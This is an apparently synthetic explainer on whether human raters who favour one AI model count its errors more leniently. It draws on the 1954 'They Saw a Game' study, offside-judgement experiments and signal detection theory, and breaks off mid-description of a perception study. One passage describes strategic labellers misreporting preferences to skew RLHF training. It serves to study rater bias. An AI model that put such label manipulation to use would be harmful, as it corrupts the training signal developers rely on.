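# Partisan asymmetry in human preference labels: do raters who favour one model's side see its errors differently?

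## What a preference label is and how a rater comes to have a side

A preference label is a rater's record of which of two answers from an AI model is better. The companies that build chatbots collect these labels in bulk from paid contractors, volunteers, their own staff and ordinary users, and use them to train models and to rank models against one another. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works as intended only if the rater's choice reflects the two answers, but other things can influence that choice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes a label as "a situated record of comparative judgment", not a direct measurement of quality.

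A preference label can reflect which side the rater favours. Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril reported in 1954 that students of two colleges, watching the same film of a football game, counted very different numbers of fouls by one of the teams. A rater comparing two chatbots also looks for faults and may have a favourite, and the question is whether having one changes the faults the rater counts.

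### From a prompt to a trained model

Suppose a rater reads two answers to the prompt "Should our city bring in rent control?" Answer A argues for rent control, answer B argues against it, and each gets one date wrong. If she chooses A, the dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Some datasets add numerical ratings or written critiques, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that pairs remain common because they are simple and fit standard models of choice. The row doesn't record why she chose A. She may have missed the wrong date in A, seen it and not cared, or simply liked the tone, since labellers sometimes reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

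Many such rows train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects scores to clicks:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will pick A about 73 times in 100. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if she picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty over many thousands of pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. A raw score therefore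 has no meaning by itself, and scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73 per cent as scores of 2 and 1.

In the last stage, the developer fine-tunes the chatbot to give answers that score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. A click therefore affects the finished chatbot only through the score. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the formula in reverse to show how much a small shift in clicks changes the scores. If raters who would have split evenly instead choose A 53 times in 100, the best-fitting gap between the two scores goes from zero to about 0.12. That is very little for one pair, but the same shift across a whole class of prompts would give one kind of answer a steady advantage.

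According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many evaluators produces a single score that depends on which people the developer sampled and how the procedure combined their choices, rather than a neutral "human preference". Who the raters are and what they favour can therefore affect the score even when the developer collects more labels.

### Three ways to have a side

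A rater can come to have a side by agreeing with what an answer says, even if she doesn't know which company's model wrote it. To someone who campaigns for rent control, for example, answer A above may sound right before she has checked any of its dates. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite some evidence of this, an analysis of existing preference data in which Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to win. The finding doesn't show whether anyone counted the errors differently, and the user whose views the answer matched may not have been the rater.

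A rater can also side with a model out of loyalty to its maker, even when the answers contain no opinion to agree with. For example, someone who has used ChatGPT every day for three years might favour a circuit-design solution headed "ChatGPT" over one headed "Claude". In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 undergraduates on a digital circuits course compared answers two at a time, knowing whether each came from GPT, Gemini or Claude. The researchers left the names visible to capture how brand recognition affects trust and perceived correctness.

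It is unclear how common such loyalty is. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of users from technology-oriented communities, found that most respondents used several assistants and treated them as interchangeable tools. It also found a large anchoring effect on satisfaction among people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT. Devoted fans may therefore be rare and milder attachments fairly common. However, satisfaction with a product is quite different from a count of its errors.

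A rater may also have a material stake in the result. For example, she may work for the company that makes model A, on a team whose bonus depends on how often A beats a rival's model. Even if she has no view on rent control and no fondness for the product, she has a reason to record a choice that she doesn't believe. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analysed this kind of misreporting mathematically. They proved that with one existing training method, a single strategic labeller can in the worst case make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the labeller does this by overstating a preference about a feature of the answers that doesn't matter to anyone, including her.

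Their labellers gain from how the finished model behaves, not from wages, so the theory fits the rent-control campaigner as well as the employee. It includes no observations of real raters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds the condition that annotators are strategic agents "once they understand the aggregation rule". This matters in practice because a contractor who sees one pair after another may have little idea how her choices are used.

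The three overlap in real people. An engineer at an AI company probably likes its model and may share the outlook its answers express. The three are still worth separating because a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, removing the company's name from the screen would not stop a rater from reacting to an opinion in the text.

### A difference of differences

Suppose that supporters of model A and supporters of model B go through the same answers from both models and list every error they find. Partisan asymmetry is then

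(errors of A counted by B's supporters − errors of A counted by A's supporters) − (errors of B counted by B's supporters − errors of B counted by A's supporters)

With some invented counts:

| | Errors counted in A | Errors counted in B |
|---|---|---|
| A's supporters | 4 | 6 |
| B's supporters | 9 | 7 |

The first bracket is 9 − 4 = 5 and the second is 7 − 6 = 1, so the asymmetry is 4.

B's supporters found more than twice as many errors in A as A's supporters did, but they also found more in B, so the first bracket alone would overstate their partisanship. They are stricter or had more time, and subtracting the second bracket removes that difference. If they became stricter still and listed two more errors in each model, the result would be (11 − 4) − (9 − 6), which is still 4. A real difference in quality between the models also cancels out. Three extra errors in A that every rater spots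 would add three to both numbers in the first bracket and leave the result unchanged.

Differences in strictness cancel exactly only when the stricter group reports the same number of extra errors for both models. Suppose neither group has a favourite, but one catches 80 per cent of all errors and the other 40 per cent. If A contains ten errors and B five, the formula gives (8 − 4) − (4 − 2) = 2, an asymmetry caused only by the difference in strictness. An experimenter can avoid this by giving both models the same number of errors, of similar difficulty, or by comparing rates instead of counts.

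Statisticians often work on the odds scale, where an interaction term is the counterpart of the double subtraction. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fits a model with one term for each rater's general severity and a separate interaction term for how that severity changes with the group being judged. Its raters were language models marking hateful comments about different identity groups, and Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 showed the most significant interactions. The method can also be applied to human raters with favourites, but the study did not test them.

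An interaction between a rater's side and the side being judged can't be assumed. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study in which crowd workers judged the truthfulness of political statements, found no evidence of an interaction between the worker's political affiliation and the statement's. The party behind the statement affected the errors (p < 0.001), but the worker's own affiliation showed no clear effect (p = 0.232). The workers may not have known the parties well, in which case many of them hardly had a side. The task resembles preference labelling, but its judgements can be checked against the truth, and it involves no AI and no comparison between two answers.

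Even a large asymmetry does not show which side is wrong. If A really contains nine errors and B seven, B's supporters may have made a perfect list, and A's supporters missed five errors in their own model. If the true numbers are four and six, A's supporters may be right and B's supporters inventing errors. The four counts in the table are the same in both cases. The same problem arises with basketball fouls, though calling fouls in a live game is very different from labelling text. *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (Price and Wolfers, 2010) found that players received more personal fouls from referee crews of the opposite race than from crews of their own, but the results could not show whether white or black referees were responsible.

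With an answer key, researchers can check whether raters notice errors. They usually create one by planting known mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI scoring for teaching videos, researchers replaced 26 of the AI's scores with wrong ones that were at least two points off and could be checked against the video. Twelve experts then reviewed the scores. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. The analysis also included 80 correct scores, because a reviewer who objected to everything would otherwise have looked perfect. The study did not group the experts by what they favoured.

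*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) came closer. Its 2,784 participants checked emissions figures from company reports. The figures were labelled on screen as an AI's work, but the researchers had written them by hand. The task had ten tables, of which only the last seven counted. Four of those had a planted error and three had none. At least a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more of the errors than sceptics did. Sceptics were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures.

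That is a difference between supporters and doubters on a task with clear correct answers, but it fills only the first bracket of the formula because there was only one AI. A sceptic who flags more of everything may just be a strict reader, and we can't subtract that strictness without a second system. A literature search found no published experiment in which researchers planted known errors in two models' answers and compared the models' supporters.

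### Errors, tastes and values

All of this applies to errors, which can be checked against the truth. But raters also disagree about many other things, such as whether an answer should be short or thorough, or whether a reply about rent should start with the tenants or the supply of housing. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) separate annotation errors, such as a misread instruction, from legitimate disagreement, which they call human label variation. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which over 30 per cent of the examples contained disagreement and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. If that is typical, most disagreement in preference data does not show that any rater made a mistake, and a study that treated every split between two camps as bias would mostly be measuring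 their values.

The statistics also have to differ between tasks with a single shared truth and tasks where each rater may have their own, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a model for each. For the shared case, it splits labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies and passing noise such as tiredness. It counts ideological bias as a stable tendency, which the model treats as the same for a given rater on every item. But a partisan's leniency depends on which model wrote the answer, so detecting it requires an interaction term between the rater and the source of the answer.

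Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no settled preference and form one on the spot from whatever stands out. Labels produced this way reflect neither an error nor a value. They think the usual assumptions hold reasonably well where one answer is clearly better, but badly for judgements about harm, neutrality or appropriateness. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the data reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A rater with no settled preference might well rely on a familiar brand or an opinion they agree with, though the paper did not test this.

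Errors are not always easy to separate from values. Two careful raters can accept the fact that an answer gives the wrong date but disagree about how much that should count against an otherwise good answer, without either being biased. The judgement becomes partisan when the same rater treats the mistake as trivial in answer A and disqualifying in answer B.

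## The 1951 football game and the 1954 study of it

On 24 November 1951, Princeton beat Dartmouth 13–0 in both colleges' last American football game of the season. Princeton had won every game that year, and its star, the halfback Dick Kazmaier, had just appeared on the cover of *Time*. Kazmaier left the field with a broken nose in the second quarter, and a Dartmouth player broke his leg in the third. The officials penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, not counting several plays on which they penalised both teams. (A penalty moves the ball a set distance against the offending team.) The Harvard Crimson's *Princeton's Caldwell Wants Stricter Roughness Penalties* (1951) reported that twelve players had needed help to leave the field.

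The colleges argued about the game for weeks. The Harvard Crimson's *Princeton's Quarterback Hits Dartmouth as Dirty* (1951) quoted the quarterback's charge that Dartmouth was "out to get" Kazmaier, and Princeton's student newspaper mostly blamed Dartmouth. Dartmouth's student newspaper replied that Princeton was complaining about dirty football only because its idol was hurt.

The two colleges' alumni magazines disagreed even about single plays. Princeton's wrote that the tackle that injured Kazmaier came well after he had thrown the ball. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Concerning the Princeton Game* (1952) reported that the referee had been close to the play and had seen nothing illegal. Nobody disputed that a Dartmouth player had kicked a Princeton player. The Dartmouth magazine called the kick inexcusable, but added that the kicker was reacting to a late block, which the officials had also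 penalised.

### The questionnaire and the film

Albert Hastorf taught psychology at Dartmouth and Hadley Cantril taught it at Princeton. They studied the quarrel in *They Saw a Game* (*Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology*, 1954). They began with a questionnaire, which they gave a week after the game to 163 Dartmouth and 161 Princeton undergraduates taking psychology courses.

Ninety-three per cent of Princeton students called the game "rough and dirty" and none called it "clean and fair". At Dartmouth, 42 per cent chose "rough and dirty", and another 39 per cent wrote in "rough and fair", which wasn't an option on the form. When asked who started the rough play, 86 per cent of Princeton students named Dartmouth. Among Dartmouth students, 36 per cent named their own team, 53 per cent blamed both teams and only 2 per cent blamed Princeton alone.

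Fifty-five per cent of Princeton students said the charges against Dartmouth were true, compared with 10 per cent of Dartmouth students. But the two groups didn't have quite the same charges in mind. Seventy-one per cent of Dartmouth students understood the charge to be that their team had tried to get Kazmaier, compared with 47 per cent at Princeton. Princeton students were much more likely to mention unnecessary roughness, which is easier to believe. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from how the students read the question.

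For the second part, Hastorf and Cantril showed a film of the game to 48 members of two Dartmouth fraternities and 49 members of two Princeton undergraduate clubs. As they watched, the students recorded every infraction they saw and marked it "mild" or "flagrant". The average counts follow, with standard deviations in brackets to show how widely individual students' counts varied.

| | Fouls counted against Dartmouth | Fouls counted against Princeton |
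|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth students (48) | 4.3 (2.7) | 4.4 (2.8) |
| Princeton students (49) | 9.8 (5.7) | 4.2 (3.5) |

The formula for partisan asymmetry gives (9.8 − 4.3) − (4.2 − 4.4) = 5.7 fouls. Nearly all of that comes from the 5.5-foul gap between the two groups' counts of Dartmouth's fouls. Dividing each gap by the two groups' pooled standard deviation gives about 1.2 for Dartmouth's fouls and about 0.06 for Princeton's. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect on this scale.

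Hastorf and Cantril reported that the gap in counts of Dartmouth's fouls was significant at the .01 level. They did not test the asymmetry itself, which would require knowing how each student's two counts were related. The published figures do allow a worst-case calculation, which assumes that the students who counted the most fouls against one team always counted the fewest against the other. Even then, the asymmetry is about 3.7 times its standard error, so chance variation between individual students is a poor explanation for it.

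### Agreement about one team

In the 1954 study's table, Dartmouth students counted almost exactly as many fouls by their own team as by Princeton, and the two groups' counts for Princeton were nearly identical. People often retell the study as though each side saw the other as the villain, which these counts contradict. For example, Vallone, Ross and Lepper wrote in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985) that Dartmouth fans saw "brutal Princeton provocations" and measured responses from their own side.

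Students from both colleges judged Dartmouth's fouls to be more severe than Princeton's, but they disagreed about how much. Dartmouth students marked about one flagrant foul for every mild one by their own team, and about one for every two by Princeton. Princeton students marked about two flagrant fouls for every mild one by Dartmouth, and about one for every three by their own team. These marks fit the usual story even less well, because if loyalty simply made people excuse their own side, Dartmouth students would have judged Princeton's fouls to be more severe.

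Combining these ratios with the average counts shows roughly where the students disagreed. Princeton students marked about 6.5 flagrant and 3.3 mild fouls against Dartmouth, while Dartmouth students marked about 2.2 of each. If we repeat the calculation for Princeton's fouls and split the asymmetry by severity, flagrant fouls account for about 4.8 of the 5.7. These numbers are approximate because the ratios are rounded, but borderline fouls clearly don't explain most of the gap.

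In *Social Perception and Social Reality*, the psychologist Lee Jussim used the study to argue that researchers have exaggerated how biased people are. His chapter *Social Reality is Not Always What it Appears To Be* accepts that the study found bias, but concludes that Hastorf and Cantril "obtained far more evidence of agreement than of bias", even among students who were angry about the game. This is a fair correction to the popular account of the study, but the conclusion depends on what one counts, because a gap of 1.2 standard deviations over one team is still very large.

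The agreement about Princeton's fouls could also be a coincidence. Suppose Princeton students were stricter, which raised their count for each team by 2.65 fouls relative to Dartmouth students' count. Suppose also that loyalty was equally strong on both sides and moved the two groups' counts 2.85 fouls apart for each team, with each group counting fewer against its own. The two effects add up to a gap of 5.5 for Dartmouth's fouls but nearly cancel for Princeton's, leaving −0.2. These are exactly the gaps in the table, so we can't tell from the averages whether only one group was partisan or both were.

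Hastorf and Cantril had no neutral group, such as students from a third college, to compare the two sides with. Vallone and colleagues included one when they showed students the same 36 minutes of television news about the 1982 massacre in Beirut's refugee camps. Pro-Israeli students estimated that 16 per cent of the references to Israel were favourable and 57 per cent unfavourable, while pro-Arab students estimated 42 and 26 per cent. Neutral students estimated 19 and 54 per cent, very close to the pro-Israeli group. Neutral people can be wrong too, but their answers at least show which side is further from the neutral view.

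### Other explanations for the gap

Students weren't randomly assigned to Dartmouth or Princeton, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Hastorf and Cantril thought this unlikely because the students came from similar backgrounds. On the questionnaire, having played football, knowing the rules and having friends on the team were equally common at both colleges and unrelated to the other answers. But the film audiences came from two fraternities and two clubs, and Hastorf and Cantril don't say whether the members watched together. If they did, groans at a late tackle could have influenced everyone in the room. The study would then be closer to a comparison of four groups than of 97 independent people, and the standard error above would be too small.

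The Dartmouth students watched the film on 7 December, two weeks after the game. The Princeton students didn't watch it until early January, so they had another month to hear about Dartmouth's dirty play.

A third of the Dartmouth students who answered the questionnaire had already seen the film, compared with 2 per cent at Princeton. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, which was not a neutral source, described repeated showings on campus, after which even the viewers most determined to find support for Princeton's charges thought they had watched an ordinary hard-fought game. Some of the Dartmouth audience may therefore have been rewatching a film that their college had already treated as proof of its innocence.

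Cantril may have told some of the Princeton students what he expected to find. In a letter to Princeton Alumni Weekly, a former student recalled an 8 a.m. lecture two days after the game, in which Cantril said there had been three games: the one Princeton fans saw, the one Dartmouth fans saw and the real one. He then used psychological theory to explain why people see what they want to see. The memory is old, and the former student doesn't say whether anyone at the lecture later took part in the study. But the questionnaire went to psychology students, so some of them could easily have been at the lecture.

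It is even harder to tell which group was right than why they differed, because nobody made a reliable count of the fouls. The officials penalised Dartmouth 2.8 times as many yards as Princeton, which is much closer to the Princeton students' ratio of 2.3 to 1 than to the Dartmouth students' ratio of about 1 to 1. The Princeton students may therefore have been more accurate, but the penalties don't establish this, because yards measure the size of penalties rather than the number of fouls, and the totals leave out the plays on which both teams were at fault. The film is also incomplete, because it followed the ball and missed much of what happened elsewhere on the field.

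The totals also don't show which fouls each student recorded. Two students who each counted four fouls against Princeton might have been counting the same four tackles or eight different ones, so the agreement about Princeton is only about the number of fouls. A study of AI answers could easily avoid this problem by asking raters to highlight each error in the text.

### Was there one game or two?

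Hastorf and Cantril concluded from these results that there is "no such 'thing' as a 'game' existing 'out there'" for people merely to observe. They argued that a football game contains a huge number of occurrences, and that an occurrence becomes an event for a spectator only when it has some significance for them. That significance depends on the spectator's purposes and past experience. They therefore considered it misleading to say that the students had different attitudes to the same game, because they had not experienced the same game.

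Their favourite example was a telegram from a Dartmouth alumnus in the Midwest, who had received the film to show to other alumni. After watching it, he wired the college to ask for the missing part, because he couldn't find the fouls he had heard so much about. Rauner Library's *No Such "Thing" as a "Game"* (2024), a post from Dartmouth's archives, identifies him as Norris Williamson and reports that the college replied that the print had been complete when it left. Williamson later wrote that "a good many experts" had watched the film and thought it was a good game, unlike the one described in the papers.

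This is a good story but weak evidence. Williamson's loyalty may have stopped him from seeing the fouls, but the newspapers may also have exaggerated them, or the worst ones may have happened away from the ball and off camera.

A less radical explanation for the counts is that the students saw much the same tackles but had different standards for what to call a foul. Someone who thought Dartmouth set out to injure Kazmaier might mark a hard tackle as flagrant, while someone who thought Dartmouth was playing tough defence might not mark it at all. Vallone and colleagues separated these possibilities in their own work. They wrote that partisans may agree on what a programme contained but judge it against different standards, or may perceive or remember different content. The psychologists Firestone and Scholl, quoted in Discover, make the more general point that whenever an experiment changes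 what people report seeing, it may have changed only their judgement.

The severity marks are compatible with this explanation. If a student becomes stricter towards one team, she will call some tackles mild fouls that she would have ignored, and call some flagrant that she would have called mild. The number of mild fouls may then change little while the number of flagrant ones rises sharply, which is roughly the pattern for Dartmouth's fouls. But students who failed to notice serious fouls by their own team could produce the same numbers. The 1954 study cannot separate the two explanations, because each tick on the form depends on both what the student saw and how she judged it.

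Later researchers have treated the study as evidence that loyalty distorts eyewitness testimony without the witness knowing. Boon and Davies (1996) objected in *Extra-stimulus influences on eyewitness perception and recall* that neither the study's purpose nor its method suited that claim. Their own updated experiment still found that people's judgements favoured their preferred teams.

The radical conclusion is also hard to apply to factual errors in AI answers, because a wrong date is wrong whether or not it matters to the rater. The conclusion is more plausible for qualities such as tone or fairness.

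### Predictions for raters of two models

The table below applies the 1954 results to the supporters of two rival models. It shows which predictions follow from the data and which need further assumptions.

| Prediction | Basis |
|---|---|
| The two camps will report different numbers of errors in at least one model. | Follows from the data |
| The gap may fall almost entirely on one model. | Follows from the data |
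| The camps will disagree more about serious errors than minor ones. | Follows from the data, using rounded ratios |
| Supporters will still report serious errors in their own model. | Follows from the data |
| The gap will fall on the model that the press has criticised. | Assumes that publicity caused the 1954 gap, and not the way Dartmouth played |
| The gap will change which answer raters prefer. | Assumes that raters choose the answer with fewer or milder errors |
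| Raters with only a mild preference for a brand will show the gap. | Assumes that a weak attachment is enough |
| Hiding the models' names will remove the gap. | Assumes that raters can't recognise their side in other ways; the students always knew which team was which |

Even the first four assume that judging text is enough like watching football. The gap may be smaller with text, at least for factual errors, because a rater can reread an answer and look up a date, while the students had to make quick decisions about fast and crowded plays. Judging whether an answer is misleading or disrespectful is probably more like judging rough play.

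The students also cared far more than most raters are likely to, because they were judging their own college after weeks of public accusations. That difference can matter. When Vallone and colleagues asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular news articles after the 1980 US presidential election, they found no general tendency to see the articles as hostile, and few of the participants still had strong feelings about either candidate. A contractor who slightly prefers ChatGPT may well behave more like those supporters than like a Princeton student in January 1952. An employee whose product is under attack might be closer to the student.

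Hastorf and Cantril never asked anyone which team had played better, so the step from counting errors to choosing an answer is also a guess. A rater might count nine errors in an answer and still prefer it because it is more useful. But if raters do choose the answer with fewer errors, the 1954 pattern would be a problem even for a balanced panel, one with equal numbers of raters from each side. In an extreme case, everyone in the Princeton camp picks Princeton's answer, while the Dartmouth camp, having counted about the same number of errors in each, splits evenly. Princeton's answer then wins 75 per cent of the time, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a score advantage of about 1.1. If the answers were equally good, this large lead would be undeserved. Equal numbers of raters cancel partisanship only when it is equally strong on both sides, and we can't tell from the 1954 averages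 whether it was.

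## Missing an error, excusing it or not reporting it

The 1954 study left open whether students missed their own team's fouls or excused them, and the same uncertainty arises whenever a rater reports few errors in answers she favours. Suppose a rater who campaigns for rent control reads an answer that supports it but gives the wrong year for a housing law, and she doesn't list the error. She may have skipped the paragraph, or read it without noticing the mistake. She may have noticed that the year was off but thought it was close enough, or counted it as an error but considered it trivial. Or she may have known it was wrong and kept quiet to help her side.

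### From looking to reporting

Each of these possibilities is a failure at a different step in judging an error. The table shows how loyalty might affect each step and what data would reveal it.

| Step | What the rater does with an answer she favours | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | Skims it, or checks fewer of its facts | She spends less time on it and runs fewer searches |
| Noticing | Reads the mistake without spotting it | She misses it despite reading as carefully as other raters, even when finding it would earn her money |
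| Classing | Gives doubtful claims the benefit of the doubt | She flags fewer claims, both wrong ones and correct ones |
| Weighing | Treats the error as minor | She flags the same errors but marks them as less serious |
| Reporting | Leaves out an error she has recognised | She admits to it in private, or when honesty pays |

The preference label is the same in all five cases. To tell them apart, a developer would also need to collect data such as highlighted errors, severity marks and reading times. Even then, a poorly designed form can make different cases look the same. If raters are asked to report only "significant errors", for example, a rater who excuses a mistake and a rater who thinks it minor will both leave the box empty.

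### Sensitivity and response bias

With an answer key, researchers can separate a rater's ability to detect errors from her willingness to call something an error. They use signal detection theory, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* describes as a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence. They assume that every passage seems wrong to the rater to some degree, and that real errors seem more wrong on average. She flags a passage when this impression is strong enough to pass her threshold.

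The calculation needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of real errors that she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct passages that she flags by mistake. Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) are then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A higher d′ means the rater is better at telling errors from correct passages. Her c is positive if she is reluctant to flag anything and negative if she flags readily.

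In the first two rows below, the rater is lenient towards her favourite model. In the third, she applies the same standard to both models but skips 30 per cent of the passages in her favourite's answers.

| | Real errors flagged | Correct passages flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's answers | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Favourite's answers, read leniently | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | 0.45 |
| Favourite's answers, 30% skipped | 56% | 14% | 1.23 | 0.46 |

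The lenient rater misses more of her favourite's errors, but she also flags fewer of its correct answers as wrong. She can tell right from wrong equally well in both models' answers, but demands more evidence before marking her favourite wrong. Counting only the errors she catches could wrongly suggest that loyalty keeps her from seeing the others.

Skipping passages produces almost the same c as leniency, because a rater flags nothing in a passage she never reads, whether it is right or wrong. But skipping also lowers d′, which leniency does not, so a higher c points to leniency only if d′ has stayed about the same. This test can fail if a dishonest rater hides only the errors she is surest about. Her hits will then fall much more than her false alarms, and the lower d′ will make it look as though she never saw the errors.

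### Offside judgements by rival fans

Nobody has published these two measures for supporters of rival AI models, but a study of football fans comes close. In *The impact of team preferences on soccer offside judgments in laypersons*, Wühr, Fasold and Memmert (2020) tested fans of the German rivals Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04. Roughly, a forward is offside if he is closer to the goal than the second-last defender when a teammate plays the ball to him. Unlike judgments of rough play, offside judgments have a correct answer, which researchers can set when they make the picture.

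In the first experiment, 36 Dortmund fans and 38 Schalke fans saw computer-drawn scenes for 80 milliseconds each and pressed a key to say whether the forward was offside. The forward was offside in half the scenes, sometimes by only a millimetre on the screen. Dortmund's players wore yellow and Schalke's wore blue. The researchers expected each group to judge its own forwards more leniently.

Dortmund fans were lenient towards their own team, but Schalke fans were not. The researchers suspected that the shirt colours were the reason. Dortmund's yellow shirts were almost as bright as the grey background, while Schalke's blue ones stood out, so a yellow forward's position may have been harder for everyone to judge. To check this, they ran a third experiment in which they showed the same pictures to 22 people who supported neither club. When the forward was barely offside, these people were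 19 percentage points less accurate with yellow forwards than with blue ones.

In the second experiment, the researchers changed the colours so that both shirts contrasted about equally with the background. They also collected more judgements from each person and adjusted the display time to keep the task difficult. They analysed data from 31 Dortmund fans and 29 Schalke fans.

| | Dortmund fans, own forward | Dortmund fans, rival forward | Schalke fans, own forward | Schalke fans, rival forward |
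|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′, Experiment 1 | 2.28 | 2.53 | 2.76 | 2.62 |
| c, Experiment 1 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| d′, Experiment 2 | 3.28 | 3.24 | 3.12 | 3.22 |
| c, Experiment 2 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

With the shirts matched, Schalke and Dortmund fans both needed more evidence to call their own forward offside. The interaction between the fans' team and the attacking team was significant for c, the threshold for calling offside (p < 0.001), but there was no sign of an interaction for d′, the ability to tell offside from onside. The shift in threshold was clear among Schalke fans but fell short of significance among Dortmund fans (p = 0.072). It was also modest. When the averages are converted back into error rates, Schalke fans missed roughly 11 per cent of their own team's offsides and 6 per cent of Dortmund's.

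The double subtraction used for partisan asymmetry would have found the bias even in the first experiment. Schalke fans' c was 0.03 lower for blue forwards than for yellow ones, and Dortmund fans' was 0.25 lower. The difference between the groups is 0.22, compared with 0.32 in the second experiment. The shirts made yellow forwards harder to judge for both groups, so the subtraction cancels most of the shirts' effect. Similarly, if one AI model writes in short numbered points that make its mistakes easy to find, its supporters may flag more errors in its answers than in its rival's even though they are being lenient. Only a comparison with the rival's supporters would show the leniency.

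After the first experiment, 92 per cent of Dortmund fans and 95 per cent of Schalke fans said they had favoured neither team. After the second, the figures were 94 and 88 per cent. Wühr and colleagues note that some fans may have given the answer that sounded best, but also that the favouritism may not have been deliberate. Either way, a developer who screened raters by asking whether they were impartial would have kept nearly all of these fans.

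The task was much simpler than judging an AI answer. The fans had a fraction of a second to judge one physical fact, could not look again, and knew before each block of pictures which team would be attacking. They also chose their own teams, so the groups could have differed in other ways, though it is hard to think of another difference that would push their judgements in opposite directions.

A more serious problem is that a change in c can have more than one cause. Wühr and colleagues interpret it as a bias in choosing a response, which leaves perception unchanged. But Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, point out that an effect on perception can also change c. If loyalty made every forward on a fan's own team look slightly further from the goal than he was, she would miss more real offsides and raise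 fewer false alarms, as if she had raised her threshold, and d′ would stay the same.

The neutral viewers in the third experiment suggest that this is a real possibility. They had no team to protect, yet their c varied with shirt colour, a visual property. It was 0.31 for yellow forwards and 0.07 for blue ones. The difference in d′ was not significant (p = 0.07), and the researchers had no explanation for the shift in c. Their results are good evidence that loyalty didn't make fans worse at telling offside from onside, but they can't show whether it changed the fans' standards or shifted how everything looked.

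### What fans noticed and remembered

If loyalty changes what people perceive, fans of opposing teams should differ while they are still watching a match. *Fandom Biases Retrospective Judgments Not Perception* (Huff, Papenmeier and colleagues, 2017) tested this during the 2013 Champions League final, which Bayern Munich won 2–1 against Borussia Dortmund. Fifty-eight committed fans, 33 of Dortmund and 25 of Bayern, each watched the live broadcast in a separate cubicle.

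Ten to twelve days later, the fans estimated how much each team had contributed to the game in ball possession, tackles won and scoring chances. Bayern fans gave Bayern more credit than Dortmund fans did, and the difference was large (0.83 standard deviations). The researchers found no such gap at the earlier stages:

- **Eye movements.** A fan's gaze matched that of rival fans as closely as it matched that of fellow fans.
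- **Segmentation.** Some fans pressed a button whenever they felt that one meaningful part of the match had ended and another had begun. The two camps pressed it at similar moments.
- **Recall.** The fans watched seven-second clips that stopped with the ball in the air and had to remember whether possession then changed. They were no more accurate about their own team.

However, they were more confident, though no more accurate, about clips that showed their own team with the ball. This could matter to a developer who gives more weight to confident raters.

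A study can miss a difference because it is too small, so Huff and colleagues also calculated how strongly their data supported there being no difference. The gaze data were about five times as likely if loyalty had no effect as if it had one, and the segmentation data about twelve times as likely. This is reasonable evidence, but the gaze result comes from only 15 fans and the first half of the match. The recall test asked about possession, not fouls, so the study doesn't show whether fans noticed or remembered their own team's fouls.

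The gaze result may not apply to reading. A television director chooses what viewers see, and a moving ball attracts everyone's eyes. A rater comparing two long answers decides which paragraphs to read closely and which claims to look up, so loyalty could affect where she looks much more than it affects where a viewer looks.

According to Wühr and colleagues, Boon and Davies showed English and Scottish students 25 clips from a match between England and Scotland. The clips contained equal numbers of offences by each side and left out the referee's decisions. The students gave their own decisions on a seven-point scale, from strict against one team to strict against the other. They favoured their own side, even though Boon and Davies had designed the procedure to prevent deliberate bias. They seemed unaware of doing so, and gave reasons that made their decisions look justified.

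This is evidence against deliberate misreporting, at least among people with nothing to gain from it. It also suggests that a rater's written explanation is a poor check on her impartiality, because a biased rater may sincerely give a good reason. But there is no set of correct answers for rough play, so the study can't separate sensitivity from response bias.

### Do wishes change what people see?

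The football studies mostly point to judgement, but some psychologists think that wishes affect perception itself. In the best-known study, *See What You Want to See*, Balcetis and Dunning (2006) told students that a computer would decide whether they drank fresh orange juice or a lumpy, foul-smelling vegetable drink. For some, a letter meant juice and a number meant the vegetable drink, and for the rest it was the other way round. The screen then showed, for 400 milliseconds, a figure that could be a B or a 13, before the computer appeared to crash. The experimenter casually asked whether anything had come up.

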